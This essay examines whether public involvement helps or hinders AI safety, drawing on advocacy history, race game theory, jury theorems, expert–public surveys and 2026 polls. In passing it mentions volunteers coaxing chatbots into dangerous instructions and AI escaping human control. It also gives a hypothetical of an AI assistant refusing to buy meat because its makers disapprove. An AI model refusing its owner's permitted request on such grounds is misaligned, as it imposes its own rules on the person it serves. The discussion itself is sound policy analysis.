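# Can the Public Contribute to AI Safety, and Can Public Opposition Obstruct It?

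## What does it mean for the public to take part in AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some of it is technical work to make systems behave as intended, and the rest is political work on rules, testing and oversight. Most of the worry is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these systems. The harms range from fraud and cyberattacks to existential risk, the possibility that humanity loses control of systems more capable than itself and dies out, or permanently ruins its future in some other way.

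In this debate, the public means people with no professional expertise in AI or AI policy, chiefly in their roles as voters, users and residents. It includes experts in other fields, such as cardiologists. For most of the field's short history, people working on AI safety saw little reason to involve the public, and many thought it risky. Since 2023, a good number have changed their minds. The remaining dispute is partly about what happens when millions of non-experts take an interest in a technology. It is also partly moral, since some hold that people are entitled to a say in any risk that others impose on them, whether or not their say improves anything.

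Opposing AI, supporting AI safety, and making AI safer are different things that are easy to confuse. A resident who fights a data centre over noise and electricity bills opposes AI, or at least that part of it, but may have no view on whether companies should test frontier models before release. Someone who wants such tests may use a chatbot every day and like it. Neither attitude makes any system safer until a company or a government acts differently because of it. Even then, the change can make AI less safe, for instance if the data centre is built in a country with weaker rules.

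### Work, judgment and pressure

"Taking part" covers at least three activities, and the complaint that the public is uninformed means something different for each.

People can do some of the work. A volunteer who spends an evening coaxing a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, and then reports what succeeded, has done a little. Here "uninformed" means lacking a skill or a piece of technical knowledge. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts offers an example: Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, guesses that many people assume somebody programmed modern AI systems. In fact training nudges an enormous number of numerical connections, over and over, until the outputs improve, and the result is about as mysterious to its makers as to anyone else. A volunteer with the wrong picture might hunt for a faulty line of code that does not exist. This sort of ignorance is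 real, but it shows up quickly in the results and instruction can cure it. (Grace's own point is that people who learned how the systems come about might worry more.)

People can also give judgments about values and acceptable risk. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%. A researcher's training helps in estimating that risk, but it helps much less in deciding whether faster medical research would justify taking it, or who should get to decide. A nurse can judge these questions without knowing how AI models are trained, but she is uninformed if nobody has told her what is at stake, including the estimate and the fact that it is a guess.

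People can also put pressure on companies and governments by voting, buying or refusing to buy, and protesting. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people rallied against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Pressure depends more on numbers than on knowledge, since an uninformed voter's ballot counts as much as anyone's. Being uninformed here means pushing for something that doesn't serve one's purpose. In *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor said that ordinary people had told them, roughly, that AI doesn't really work, that companies use it as an excuse for layoffs, and that its rich backers won't let it fail. The contributor found this inconsistent, but it is fairly consistent as a view of corporations.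 A voter who holds it has good reason to punish AI companies but no reason to ask for tests of dangerous capabilities, because on this view AI has none.

### The inside game

Campaigners distinguish between an inside game, seeking change through experts, officials and company staff, and an outside game, seeking it through voters, protest and campaigns. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 essay, describes the inside game at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, where about 70% of the work consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. The outside game takes place in the press, in public statements and on video creators' channels.

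AI safety began almost entirely as the work of insiders. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, was founded in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was badly wrong, and the institute turned to making such systems safe. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared "majoritarian" strategies, which need a movement large enough to win in public policy, with local ones that a small group can carry out. He argued that local strategies were ordinarily the better choice, because movements take enormous effort and a good deal of luck, and history books leave out most of those that failed.

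Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's main funder, made AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its then head, Holden Karnofsky, warned at the time in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that efforts to raise the profile of the risks could contribute to crude or inaccurate media coverage, which could lead to premature or counterproductive regulation. He believed that this had already happened to some degree.

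Temperament was also part of the reason. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews with 17 specialists from March 2023 to February 2024, Jamie Bernardi blamed a mistrust of governments in the circles the field grew out of. Holly Elmore, who later led the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that people who enjoyed technical puzzles had used motivated reasoning to conclude that solving them would save the world. Both were critics looking back, so their accounts of other people's motives deserve some caution, but they fit the near-taboo on even discussing whether to slow AI down that Grace described at closer range in 2022. Grace thought the taboo came partly from a belief that only an intellectual elite could follow the argument for AI risk. Grace had explained the argument to Uber drivers, a therapist and a make-up artist, and remembered no particular trouble.

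### The fear that publicity starts a race

One AI-specific reason for discretion was that public attention could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A participant in *AGI and Mainstream Culture*, a LessWrong thread from about 2017, argued that few governments or investors would hurry to build AGI as long as most people thought of it as something from the *Terminator* films. Once AGI looked like a way for whoever built it first to take over the world, they would hurry, and safety research would have less time to catch up. The participant was not sure of the argument, since attention also attracts researchers and public money.

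The usual supporting example is *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how advanced AI could escape human control. Transformer writes that the book "partially motivated" the founding of OpenAI in 2015, but the evidence for this is only suggestive. Sam Altman, who co-founded the company, praised the book that year in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Elon Musk, another co-founder, publicly recommended it. But in court in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reports, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for siding with humans. Both accounts could be true, since the book could have influenced Musk's side of that argument. However, the University of Oxford's *AI* impact statement, which reports over 250,000 sales and credits the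 book with helping to win over Open Philanthropy, does not list OpenAI among its effects.

According to *Big Picture AI Safety*, concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five of the 17 specialists thought it was probably bad that the three companies exist. One of them, Daniel Filan, compared the situation to a world in which people terribly worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

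This only partly supports the fear. It shows that warnings about AI can recruit people to build it, but those people were founders and investors, the inside game's target audience, rather than voters.

Grace worked through a small model that helps to show what the fear depends on. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In this plain arms race it always pays to build. Now add a chance that any building at all destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units. If that chance is 50%, one player's expected payoffs are these:

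| | Rival builds | Rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold off** | −10 | 0 |

The best move is now to copy the rival. More generally, if *p* is the chance of disaster, building alone returns 9 − 20*p*, which beats holding off (zero) only when *p* is under 45%. Building against a rival who also builds returns −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 only when *p* is under 90%. So players who think disaster unlikely will race whatever the other does, players who think it nearly certain never will, and those in between will decide based on what they expect the other to do. Grace says the payoffs are made up, so nobody should take the 45% seriously. But the choice to race still depends on how likely the players think disaster is, and publicity can change that belief. Publicity about the danger discourages a race, though publicity about the prize encourages one.

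A reply in *AGI and Mainstream Culture* made a similar argument without the algebra. It said that advocates mostly spread awareness of the risk rather than the capability, and that nobody knows whether awareness among leaders would be more likely to lead to an arms race than to international cooperation. OpenAI is an awkward case for that reply because *Superintelligence* is entirely about danger. People who think disaster is likely if a rival builds AGI, but less likely if they build it themselves, can accept the whole warning and still race.

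If the AI safety field keeps quiet to prevent a race and the race happens anyway, the public may be both uninformed and hard to inform. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

### What the sceptics said in 2017

In August 2017 Zach Freitas-Groff, a blogger with an interest in evidence-based policy and animal advocacy, asked whether work on AI safety should include public outreach. The question went against the grain. The predominant view, as he put it in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, was that only research was useful at that point and that even outreach to elites should wait. The answers he received came down to four:

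1. There was nothing to ask for. Nobody knew how to make an advanced AI system safe, so nobody knew what a law should require.
2. Regulation could tie the hands of ethical developers and leave the field to bad ones, much as industries move to countries with fewer rules.
3. The problems lay almost entirely in the future. Working on AI safety in 2017 was like working on climate change in 1900.
4. On autonomous weapons, the one issue already at hand, it was unclear how harmful they would be.

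Little of this concerns the public's ignorance. Three of the four answers are about timing or missing knowledge, and would stop applying as the technology arrived and policy proposals took shape. Only the worry that regulation would fall on the careful developers would remain once the technology was better understood, and it applies just as much to rules that experts obtain quietly.

Freitas-Groff was only partly persuaded. He thought some goals, such as coordination among the main developers, already seemed within reach. He agreed that confrontational campaigns to win over the public might backfire by dividing opinion along party lines, but saw no reason why careful and friendly ones must do so.

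### The turn to the public

The comparison with 1900 stopped working after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In *TIME* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In May, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

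The reaction surprised people who had expected ridicule for years. In a strategy update of January 2024, MIRI reported that the public and policymakers had been more receptive than it expected and their responses "pretty reasonable". The *TIME* article had been the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees for their estimates of the probability of doom. MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably now come before research, partly because this reception gave it hope and partly because it judged that research, its own and the field's, was going far too slowly to prevent disaster. That judgement had already led it to scale back its technical programme since late 2020. A dissenting note in the update argued for keeping a substantial focus on research, and for aiming technical arguments at government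 advisers and company decision-makers instead of philosophical ones at the public.

MIRI's turn towards the public was limited. Its communications strategy, published in May 2024, aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, but its main audience was still policymakers and their staff. The public mattered to MIRI because elected officials want to please their constituents. The institute planned to write, give interviews and produce a book, but not to organise protests or grass-roots campaigns, which it thought did not suit its strengths.

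Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Transformer reports that by the following spring, the two had met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and Soares had spoken at the rally outside Anthropic.

Eight of the 17 specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* said, when asked about mistakes in the field, that AI safety had been too insular, and three said that it had underrated public support and policy. The interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so more than three may have shared the second view. Several of the eight meant the field's distance from universities or from AI ethics researchers, so not all eight can be counted as having come to favor public outreach.

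### Of little use, or a hindrance

The remaining sceptical thesis has two parts, which people often state together. The first is that the public can contribute little, because people who do not understand AI cannot do the research, will misjudge the risks, and can tell a legislator nothing that an expert could not say better. The second is that the public may hinder AI safety. Public attention could set off a race, polarise the issue, or produce hasty rules that bind only the careful developers. The commentator Anton Leicht also fears that a popular movement could lose sight of existential risk.

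The objection that the public has nothing useful to contribute to AI safety is separate from the objection that its involvement is dangerous. A well-informed public might still do harm by alerting a rival government, and an ignorant one might do some good by frightening a legislature into passing a rule that experts had drafted. If the public were merely useless, involving it would waste some time and money but endanger nobody. Those who claim that public involvement makes AI safer have to answer both objections. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay, makes a different claim, that the companies and investors behind a technology which will reach everyone should not shape its rules. Defending that claim does not require answering either objection.

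By late 2026, people were trying to influence AI policy both through public campaigns and from inside governments. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from that year, took a position that would have seemed eccentric in 2017, while *The invisible side of AI governance* guessed that perhaps 90% of policy work inside governments still happened out of public view. The industry was also courting voters. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring, ahead of the November midterm elections.

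## Does a lack of expertise make public judgment useless?

Critics of democracy have long argued that most people know too little to govern well. The claim that the public can contribute little to AI safety is a version of their argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Good decisions about AI safety require technical knowledge.
2. The public lacks this knowledge and has little reason to acquire it.
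3. People who judge without the necessary knowledge make mistakes, and asking more of them does not make the mistakes go away.
4. So public input adds noise or bias to decisions that experts would make better alone.

In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann described the public's ignorance by comparing the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row of a theatre, who feels a duty to follow the play but can't quite stay awake. He thought policy was too remote from ordinary lives for people to do much better.

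In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why voters might not be to blame for knowing little about an issue. Learning about it takes time, and one vote almost never changes the result. Suppose a better AI policy would be worth $1,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the matter. Then informing herself is worth about a hundredth of a cent. Downs called this rational ignorance. It has nothing to do with intelligence, so a cardiologist has no more reason than anyone else to spend an evening reading about AI testing.

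The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are irrational as well as uninformed. In his view, a mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so people keep the beliefs they enjoy and tend to make mistakes in the same direction. Crooked Timber's *No-Bullshit Democracy* (2023), a reply to Caplan and other critics, describes their remedies. Caplan prefers markets, which he thinks charge people a "user fee" for irrationality. The law professor Ilya Somin, who compares public ignorance to pollution, wants tighter limits on what democracies can decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan proposes epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, in which some people would have weaker voting rights than others, or none. Only Brennan's remedy is much use to someone who wants experts to regulate AI, since markets and smaller government would leave AI to the companies.

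Some people in AI safety add that their field is unusually easy to get wrong, because there are more ways to make the situation worse than better. Strangers are easily persuaded that a machine far cleverer than people would be dangerous, but their agreement may not mean much, because people are also easily persuaded to buy lottery tickets.

### Can many poor judges make a good one?

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem that seems to show that numbers help. In the theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of picking the correct option, and the voters' errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong tells you nothing about the others. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

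If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. On average, 55 or 56 of them vote correctly. The count typically differs from that average by about five, so the majority is wrong only when the count falls at least that far below average. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
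|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 16% | 0.1% |

(With 10,000 voters at 51%, the figure is about 97.7%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives 99.97%, which looks like a slip.)

A larger number of voters magnifies whatever tendency they have, so it matters whether uninformed voters guess at random or lean the wrong way. If one voter in ten knows the answer and the rest toss a coin, a voter picked at random is right 55% of the time (10% plus half of 90%). A majority of 1,001 such voters is almost sure to be right, because the random guesses tend to cancel out, so the ignorance that Downs described would do little harm. But if the uninformed voters lean slightly the wrong way, as Caplan expects, and are each right only 40% of the time, the average across all voters falls to 46%. A majority of 1,001 is then right in fewer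 than one case in a hundred.

On these assumptions, a public that knows nothing about AI and has no bias is safer to consult than one whose members know a little but share a wrong idea. Surveys can give some evidence about which one the real public resembles.

The assumption of independence is much harder to defend. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. People read the same news, use the same concepts and hear the same witnesses, so anything that misleads one will probably mislead others.

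Suppose voters must judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and they all rely on the same press coverage. The coverage is sound four times in five, and each voter then has a 60% chance of being right. The rest of the time it is misleading, and the chance drops to 35%. Each voter is still right 55% of the time on average. But a majority of 101 voters is now right about 78% of the time instead of 84%, and a majority of a million is right 80% of the time. Adding more voters can't raise that figure, because most of them will be wrong whenever the coverage is misleading.

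Discussion makes people's votes even less independent, because they end up sharing sources, but it also gives each person more information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion usually improves people's judgments, although groups sometimes follow a bad leader or spread misleading evidence. The benefits of discussion are part of the case for citizens' assemblies, where people hear from experts before they vote.

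The precision of the question also matters. A panel of climate experts can more easily recognise that temperatures will rise than that they will rise by 2.3 degrees, since the evidence will usually fit 2.2 or 2.4 about as well. Likewise, people may be decent judges of whether companies should test for dangerous capabilities but hopeless at judging which test score should stop a release.

### Does diversity beat ability?

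Lu Hong and Scott Page published a bolder theorem about mixed groups in 2004. It concerns a large pool of problem-solvers who search for the best of many possible solutions, each using a different method and taking over where another gets stuck. If every solver sometimes fails when working alone, and someone in the pool can improve on any answer short of the best, then a large enough group drawn at random from the pool will typically outperform an equally large group of its best individuals.

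A simple example makes this less surprising. Suppose there are four designs, A to D, and D is the best. Anna can get to D from A or C but gets stuck at B. Ben can get to D from B but gets stuck at A and C. Starting from a random design, Anna reaches D three times in four and Ben reaches it half the time. Ten people who think exactly like Anna still reach D only three times in four, but Anna and Ben together always reach it, because each can move on from the designs where the other gets stuck.

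The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem in 2013 to argue that democracy can be expected to produce better decisions than rule by experts. Even able experts get stuck in the same places if they all think alike.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem proves very little. In the proof, the "best" group is effectively copies of a single solver who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. The random group contains solvers who are assumed to be able, between them, to escape from every wrong answer, so it is unsurprising that the random group wins. The toy case has the same weakness, because it works only if Ben knows the way out of B.

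This criticism doesn't refute the everyday point that a team whose members all share a blind spot gains little from another member who has it too. But an electorate is not much like Anna and Ben. Ben is useful because he can do part of the problem, and because Anna agrees that D is better once she sees it. Somebody who can't improve on any wrong answer adds nothing, and people who disagree about what a better outcome would be can't take turns improving on one another's answers. The theorem therefore supports mixed teams of people who can each do some of the work more than it supports a referendum on AI.

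### How far should anyone defer to the experts?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that supporters of expert rule can also use Condorcet's theorem. If eleven experts are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is correct about 99% of the time. Matching them would take roughly 500 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time.

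However, shared errors hurt experts too. Suppose the experts' common training and assumptions serve them well on four questions in five, where each expert has a 95% chance of being right, but mislead them on the fifth, where the chance falls to 20%. Each expert is still right 80% of the time on average, but the panel of eleven is now also right only about 80% of the time, which makes it hardly more accurate than a single expert.

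There is some reason to expect errors of this kind in frontier AI. The people who know most about a new model usually work for the company that built it, and many own shares in that company. Even if they are honest, this could incline them all to resolve doubts in the same direction. AI safety researchers have their own shared inclinations. Someone who has spent ten years studying the danger of extinction may find it hard to conclude that the danger is small.

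Experts also disagree with one another. Grace reported a median estimate, but individual specialists range from near certainty to near dismissal, so advice to defer to the experts gives little help to a politician who has to choose among them. *Against Epistocracy* (Gunn, 2019) makes a similar objection to Brennan's proposal. Gunn argues that social scientists tend to disagree and that political knowledge often goes with dogmatism, so it is unclear why the mistakes of knowledgeable people should be less damaging than those of ordinary voters.

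The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people are more competent than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The people an epistocracy excluded could therefore fairly object to it. Any test of expertise is also likely to favour people of similar backgrounds, who may share the same biases. Even Somin (2019), who is harsh about voters, partly agrees, suggesting in *The promise and peril of epistocracy* that the system's biggest shortcoming may be that nobody has the knowledge to make it work well.

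These objections apply more to politics than to engineering. Recognising a competent AI tester is probably easier than recognising a competent ruler, because a tester either finds the flaw or doesn't. And experts' failings do not make voters better informed. If company scientists are too close to their product, the obvious remedy is to hire other scientists. Voters can, however, remove the officials who do the hiring, which takes less knowledge than checking the scientists' work. *Power, not Wisdom* defends democracy on similar grounds, which do not require voters to be wise.

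Elections and expertise are also compatible. Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a well-designed representative democracy can put a particularly competent group of citizens in charge. The AI sceptic can accept all this and still prefer that voters pay attention to something else. But the sceptic is then disputing how much the public should decide, and can no longer conclude from its ignorance that it should decide nothing.

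### The people who know where it hurts

The philosopher John Dewey, Lippmann's best-known critic, replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts needed to hear from the public partly to find out what the problems were, since the public often has knowledge that experts lack. A parent may notice that a chatbot is making a teenager more withdrawn long before anyone designs a test for it.

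Social scientists writing in The Conversation point out that the public had almost no part in the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering. They argue that a broader meeting would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and that today's expensive gene therapies for sickle cell disease might then have been more affordable. The first claim is plausible, but the second is doubtful because it assumes that a conference agenda could have influenced drug prices half a century later.

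Dewey's argument applies well to fraud, lost jobs and noisy data centres, since people feel these harms and can report them. It applies less well to the gravest risks, because nobody has experienced such harms yet, and if they are as severe as some researchers fear, nobody would survive to report them. People can still tell experts what they would most hate to lose, but ordinary experience is not much of a guide to whether an AI system might escape human control.

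### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Even with a perfect forecast, somebody would still have to decide whether a model's benefits justify the danger of releasing it, and technical training helps little with that decision.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in public spaces, addresses the public's lack of expertise by dividing the work. Residents would have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, and experts would contribute within those boundaries. Bus passengers, for example, would not have to set technical parameters.

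The British nuclear industry has explicit limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year counts as unacceptable there, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly rely instead on capability thresholds, which require a company to take certain precautions once its model can do a certain thing, such as give serious help with a cyberattack. These thresholds do not require anyone to estimate how likely harm is or how bad it would be.

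*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that thresholds can implicitly encode judgments about how much risk is tolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that used a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, as one of its warning signs. The reviewers thought the choice seemed arbitrary without further justification, and they found no evidence that the developer had asked the public what level of risk it would accept. A citizen reading the company's policy could not have told how much danger the score represented, and the company may not have known either.

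Facts and values are hard to separate in practice. Suppose testers try 100 times to get dangerous biological advice out of a model, and fail every time. A model that gives such advice in 3% of attempts would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100, and one that gives it in 4.5% of attempts would have about a 1% chance. A cautious tester who wants 99% confidence must allow for a rate of up to 4.5%, while one who is content with 95% need only allow for 3%. Statistical expertise alone cannot settle which level of confidence to require, because that depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, which is a question about values. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk.

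Value judgments about risk also depend on facts. Many developers ask how much risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that they use different baselines. If each company compares its new model with the most dangerous one already available, every release can seem to add almost no risk while the total risk grows. People who say they would accept "a small additional risk" may not realise which baseline it is measured against.

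Measurement is a bigger obstacle. If the public decided that a frontier model must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year, nobody could check whether a model met that limit. Even a hundred trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred. Experts would have to turn the limit into tests, and they would then make many of the choices that the public was supposed to make by setting it.

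This weakens the division of labour but doesn't ruin it. Experts can show people the consequences of a choice instead of asking them for a number. For instance, they might say that a stricter test would delay a useful model by about six months and halve the chance of missing a dangerous flaw. A retired bus driver can have a sensible opinion about that. The driver's opinion, like the chief executive's, is only as good as the experts' estimates.

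### A say in risks that others impose

A surgeon knows more about an operation than the patient does but still needs the patient's consent. Some people think the public similarly has a right to a say in the risks that technology imposes on it. *The Right to AI* (2025) appeals to the democratic principle that people should have input into decisions that affect them, and warns that AI policy could otherwise be left to unaccountable elites.

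In a 2023 editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?", the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they were criticizing a narrowly technical approach to safety that focuses on the AI system and neglects the society around it.

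The surgical comparison has limits. A patient can refuse an operation, but if every person on Earth could veto any risky technology, almost none would be developed. The public's say has to be weaker than a veto, such as a vote or a hearing. A vote in one country also gives no say to people in other countries, who would share in any global catastrophe. And a decision to stop can harm people without their consent too, if it delays treatments that would have saved them.

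Steingrüber and Baum examine a related argument about who should choose the values that AI systems follow. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove, which might count as coercing its owner. Anyone who uses this case to argue for democracy over expert rule would have to show that a system's built-in values can coerce people, that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts have no other way to avoid or justify it. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at each step. For example, the owner isn't coerced if they can easily switch to another assistant or buy the meat in person, and a market with several different assistants would solve the problem without a vote.

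A person who dislikes one AI assistant can switch to another, but cannot opt out of the catastrophic risk from a dangerous model that someone else releases. The case for giving the public a say is therefore stronger for large-scale safety than for how a chatbot behaves in conversation.

Two of their other difficulties remain. Every voting procedure has rules, and people who reject those rules will not consider themselves bound by the result. People with very different values may also agree on too little to be useful. If they agree only that AI should not kill everyone, the testers will need further instructions. Filling the gap with whatever the majority believes is also dangerous. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that looks for the majority's supposedly true values and pushes minorities to go along with them.

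The best-known philosophical attack on the whole idea is by Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*. Himmelreich opposes giving more people a more direct part in more decisions about AI, and has five objections:

- The call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer any real demand for legitimacy.
- It overlaps with institutions that already govern AI.
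- It uses up resources, and this leads to injustices.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt people to call for it.

The objection about resources is hard to dismiss, because participation takes time and some people have more of it than others. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, share this worry and prefer indirect democratic oversight, which requires less of citizens. *The urban right to AI* replies that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the expense should be weighed against the consequences of harmful or illegitimate systems. This is a fair answer for a few large decisions, such as how much risk to tolerate before a release, but not for the thousands of small ones involved in building a model. *Democratic AI is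 Possible* (2024) suggests a further condition, that the power given to a public process should match its quality, including how representative and well informed it is.

The objections about legitimacy and overlap are weaker for frontier AI. It makes more sense to vote on a product that could kill people who have never used it than on how a streaming service recommends films. Existing institutions make public participation redundant only if they cover the decision, but companies have largely written their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further and treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they allow that democratising AI may well have drawbacks.

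Himmelreich wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic rather than leave AI to engineers. For frontier AI, that could mean an agency that sets limits on risk, publishes its reasons and answers to elected officials. Voters would need to decide whether they trust the people who test models, but they would not need to know how to do the testing. Where no such agency exists, someone has to persuade a legislature to create it.

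## What do people know and want when it comes to AI?

In July 2026, researchers led by Rutgers University asked 5,154 American adults to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Respondents scored 48% on average, according to *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Random guessing would have averaged 50% if they had to choose between two answers. People who used AI every day averaged only 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how it works.

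The average score of 48% seems to fit Downs's voters, who know little, better than Caplan's, who tend to make the same mistakes. But people would also average 48% if they scored 80% on six statements and 16% on the other six, and most of them would then share the same mistake on each of the second six. Only the results for each statement could show which is the case.

How much people say they know about AI depends a good deal on the question. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of all adults said they understood the basics, up from 50% in late 2024. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how much they felt they knew about AI, 45% said a great deal or a good amount, compared with 47% a year earlier.

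In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation. The institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, campaigns for such regulation. People may also learn about AI because they are already worried about it, so the result doesn't show that teaching people about AI would change their views. It is still evidence against the idea that demand for regulation comes mainly from ignorance.

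The best-known comparison of the public with experts gives a similar result, at least on rules. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. The experts were far more optimistic. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. eWeek adds that 51% of the public, but only 15% of the experts, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

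Some of that gap may come from differences in knowledge, but some surely comes from selection, since people who dislike AI seldom make a career of it. People who work in AI also stand to gain more from its success. But McClain and colleagues found that both experts and the public wanted more personal control over AI and worried that government would regulate it too little, so expert opinion offers little support for overruling the public on regulation.

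### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026, leaders of the main AI companies called for a slower pace of development, and President Trump rejected the idea. Pollsters surveyed the public during and after the argument.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

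CBS News and the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18 (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. They preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the country needed it to compete and many hoped for medical discoveries.

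The firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on September 13–15. Respondents chose between two statements, roughly that AI is good enough now, so development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because the benefits are significant. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% chose the pause and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax (2026). Support for a pause was lowest in Germany and highest in Britain.

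All six countries are rich and Western (the others were the United States, Canada, France and Spain), so these results don't represent public opinion worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that majorities in most of the 30-plus countries it covers think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic.

In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, a third of Americans saw a high risk of AI causing human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Although 57% called AI bad for society, half said it was good for them personally.

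Most people say AI is moving too fast, but that doesn't mean most of them support AI safety measures. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main concern was the possible loss of jobs, including his own. He pictured driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night, and he also brought up *The Terminator*. A law requiring companies to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities would address the kind of threat shown in the film, but it would not protect his job.

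### Are these real opinions?

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason for doubt in the 1960s. He used a study that asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been slowly changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two, but they matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views while most of the others answered more or less at random. He called such answers non-attitudes.

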